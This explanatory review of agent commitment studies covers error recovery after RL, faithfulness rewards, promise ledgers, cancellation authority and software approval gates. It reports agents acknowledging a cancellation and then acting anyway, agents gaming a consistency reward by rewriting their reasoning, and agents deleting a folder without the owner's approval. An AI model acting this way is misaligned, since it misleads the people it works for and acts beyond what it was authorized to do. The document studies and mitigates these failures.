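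Training on whole tasks can improve an agent's recovery from errors without rewarding it for admitting them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a small Qwen agent before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final result. From the same situation in a programming task, the trained agent chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time. After the experimenters inserted an error, it did so 67.3% of the time, and it completed 38.5% of these tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained agent. The trained agent's advantage shrank or disappeared when it had few turns left to recover. Such training is therefore less reassuring when an agent can't undo its actions, such as permanently deleting a folder.

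Developers can also directly reward agents for matching their actions to their words. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained phone agents with one reward for the correct action and another for an action that fits the preceding reasoning. Success on their trap tests rose from 13.88% to 80.21%. The training also included examples of backing out when the screen doesn't show the necessary evidence, so the gain can't be credited to the second reward alone. An agent can also earn a reward for consistency by changing its reasoning to fit the action. Claude did something similar in the Diner's Dilemma, where it stopped breaking its announcements by announcing the expensive meal.

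### Ledgers and the right to cancel a promise

An agent that works for a team has to remember its promises and know when they no longer apply. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the agent to book a room once the agenda is final, and the agent promises to. Later, someone cancels the request. After one or twenty more steps, the agenda becomes final, and the agent has to decide whether to book the room.

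Wei and colleagues adopt the rule that only Alice, someone she names or someone authorized by company policy can release the agent from the promise. Rank alone isn't enough. An agent can drop the promise because someone without that right said so, which is an unauthorized release, or carry it out after Alice or her delegate has canceled it, which is an override. Both errors need to be measured because an agent that never booked anything would have no overrides.

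Smaller models mostly made the second error. Qwen3.5-9B still did what it had promised, such as booking a room, in 69% of runs after Alice herself had canceled. It often replied "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday" and then booked the room a few turns later. Larger models seldom did this, but they often deferred to the wrong person. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs when a colleague canceled it directly. Without a stated policy, this is sometimes reasonable, since the colleague may well be passing on what Alice wants.

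Wei and colleagues then gave the models different pieces of missing information. One sentence explaining that a promise belongs to the person who received it reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorized releases from 28% to 7%, averaged over direct cancellations and hints, but it barely affected overrides in the smaller models. To find out what would reduce those overrides, the researchers added a record of the promise to the context at every turn. The table shows how often models carried out a canceled promise.

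| Model | No record | Record of whom the agent owes | Record that also notes a valid cancellation | Ledger kept by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 63% | 24% | 6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53% | 74% | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 37% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 47% | 58% | 24% |

A record that only named Alice made three of these models worse, because it still showed the promise as open after she canceled. Noting the cancellation helped every model except Llama. The cancellation was already in the conversation, and the model had usually acknowledged it, so the note only repeated it when the model had to act. Letting the models reason first also helped, lowering the override rate from 67% to 33% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 53% to 9% for Gemma. Both results fit the second account, that models have the information but don't use it.

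For the last column, the agents kept their own ledgers, using one tool to add promises and another to update them. The very low override rates are partly misleading, because an agent that drops more promises for any reason will also override fewer cancellations. With no policy on who could cancel, Gemma recorded 84% of invalid cancellations as valid, and its unauthorized releases rose from 11% to 55% (after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway).

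Adding a one-paragraph policy on who may cancel corrected much of this. Gemma's false entries fell to 14%, and GPT-6 Luna's fell from 42% to 0%. Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both the ledger and the policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, but their intervals overlapped. The researchers wrote the original promise and its first ledger entry for the agent, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents reliably record their own promises.

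### Rules that software enforces

Even an accurate ledger works only if the model follows it. In a stricter design, the model can only propose an action, and ordinary software controls whether it is executed. In the folder example, the deletion tool could run only after the owner clicks a button, so deleting the folder would require the owner's approval even if the agent broke its promise to ask.

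Software can check a decision most easily when the model writes it in a fixed form. In the poker experiment, *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), a labeled decision line let a program reliably compare the model's decision with its move. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to joint work in Minecraft. One agent proposes, in a compact language, what it will do next and what its partner should do. Software checks that the two parts fit together before either agent acts, and afterwards checks the game for the expected result, such as planks or a crafting table.

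The compact language cut the median time to reach an agreement by 68.2% compared with free-form messages, but task success was the same. Zhu and colleagues also score whether agents keep a commitment separately from whether they complete the task, because two agents can do exactly what they agreed and still produce the wrong result.

Other designs keep the model's text from taking effect until it passes a check. In *AstronOS* (2026), the model's output enters the official record only after it passes a check and the software commits the change. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes software that compares a proposed action with the available evidence, outstanding obligations and remaining budget. Important details of the action must come from the user's trusted request or an accepted record, so the model can't authorize a detail just by asserting it.

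It also matters who can edit the ledger. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), outside software maintains the task list under fixed rules, and the agents that do the tasks can't edit it. That would have prevented Gemma from writing a colleague's cancellation into the record. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) applies the same separation to business deals. An airline's agent and a hotel's agent can negotiate a block of rooms, but each company must authorize the deal, and the booking must draw on the hotel's actual inventory.

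These controls depend on how good their rules are and which actions they cover. *AstronOS* states that it does not guarantee that the accepted facts are true or that the acceptance rule is sound. An agent without a deletion tool may still be able to delete a folder from the command line. Software is also better at blocking a forbidden action than at making an agent do something well. It can require approval before a deletion, but it can't easily ensure that an agent notices which folder its owner still needs.

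### Matching remedies to causes

The table sets remedies beside the causes they address, including several from earlier experiments.

| Suspected cause | Remedies that helped | Remedies that did little or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a fact | Facts about the runtime, for models without tools | The same facts, for models with a scheduler |
| The model lacks a rule | A policy on who may cancel, for larger models | The same policy, for smaller models that overrode cancellations; a pot-odds rule in the poker prompt |
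| The model can't find its error | Specific feedback from a reliable checker; SCoRe on programming | A bare request to review the answer; supervised training on successful corrections |
| The model has the information and doesn't use it | "Wait" after a wrong answer; a note of the cancellation at every turn; repeating the plan every five steps | A directive card, for getting models to call the scheduler |
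| The model promises because promising sounds helpful | The directive card and rewriting, for models without tools | Facts about the runtime, which left a quarter of responses failing |

The failures in the right-hand column often reveal more about the cause than the successes do. When a model acknowledges a cancellation and then ignores it, better rules about who may cancel can't help much, because the model has already accepted that the cancellation is valid. Successes are harder to interpret, particularly when the remedy is training. Reinforcement learning made the models in the button game explore more, but it may have changed their knowledge, their habits or both.

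A remedy that helps one model can also make another behave worse. The policy on who may cancel nearly eliminated GPT-6.1 Sol's unauthorized releases, but GPT-6 Luna's overrides rose from 21% to 49% under the same policy. A developer whose agent deletes folders without asking should therefore test remedies on that agent, starting with the simplest, such as restating the promise just before each deletion. Until one works reliably, the deletion tool should require the owner's approval.
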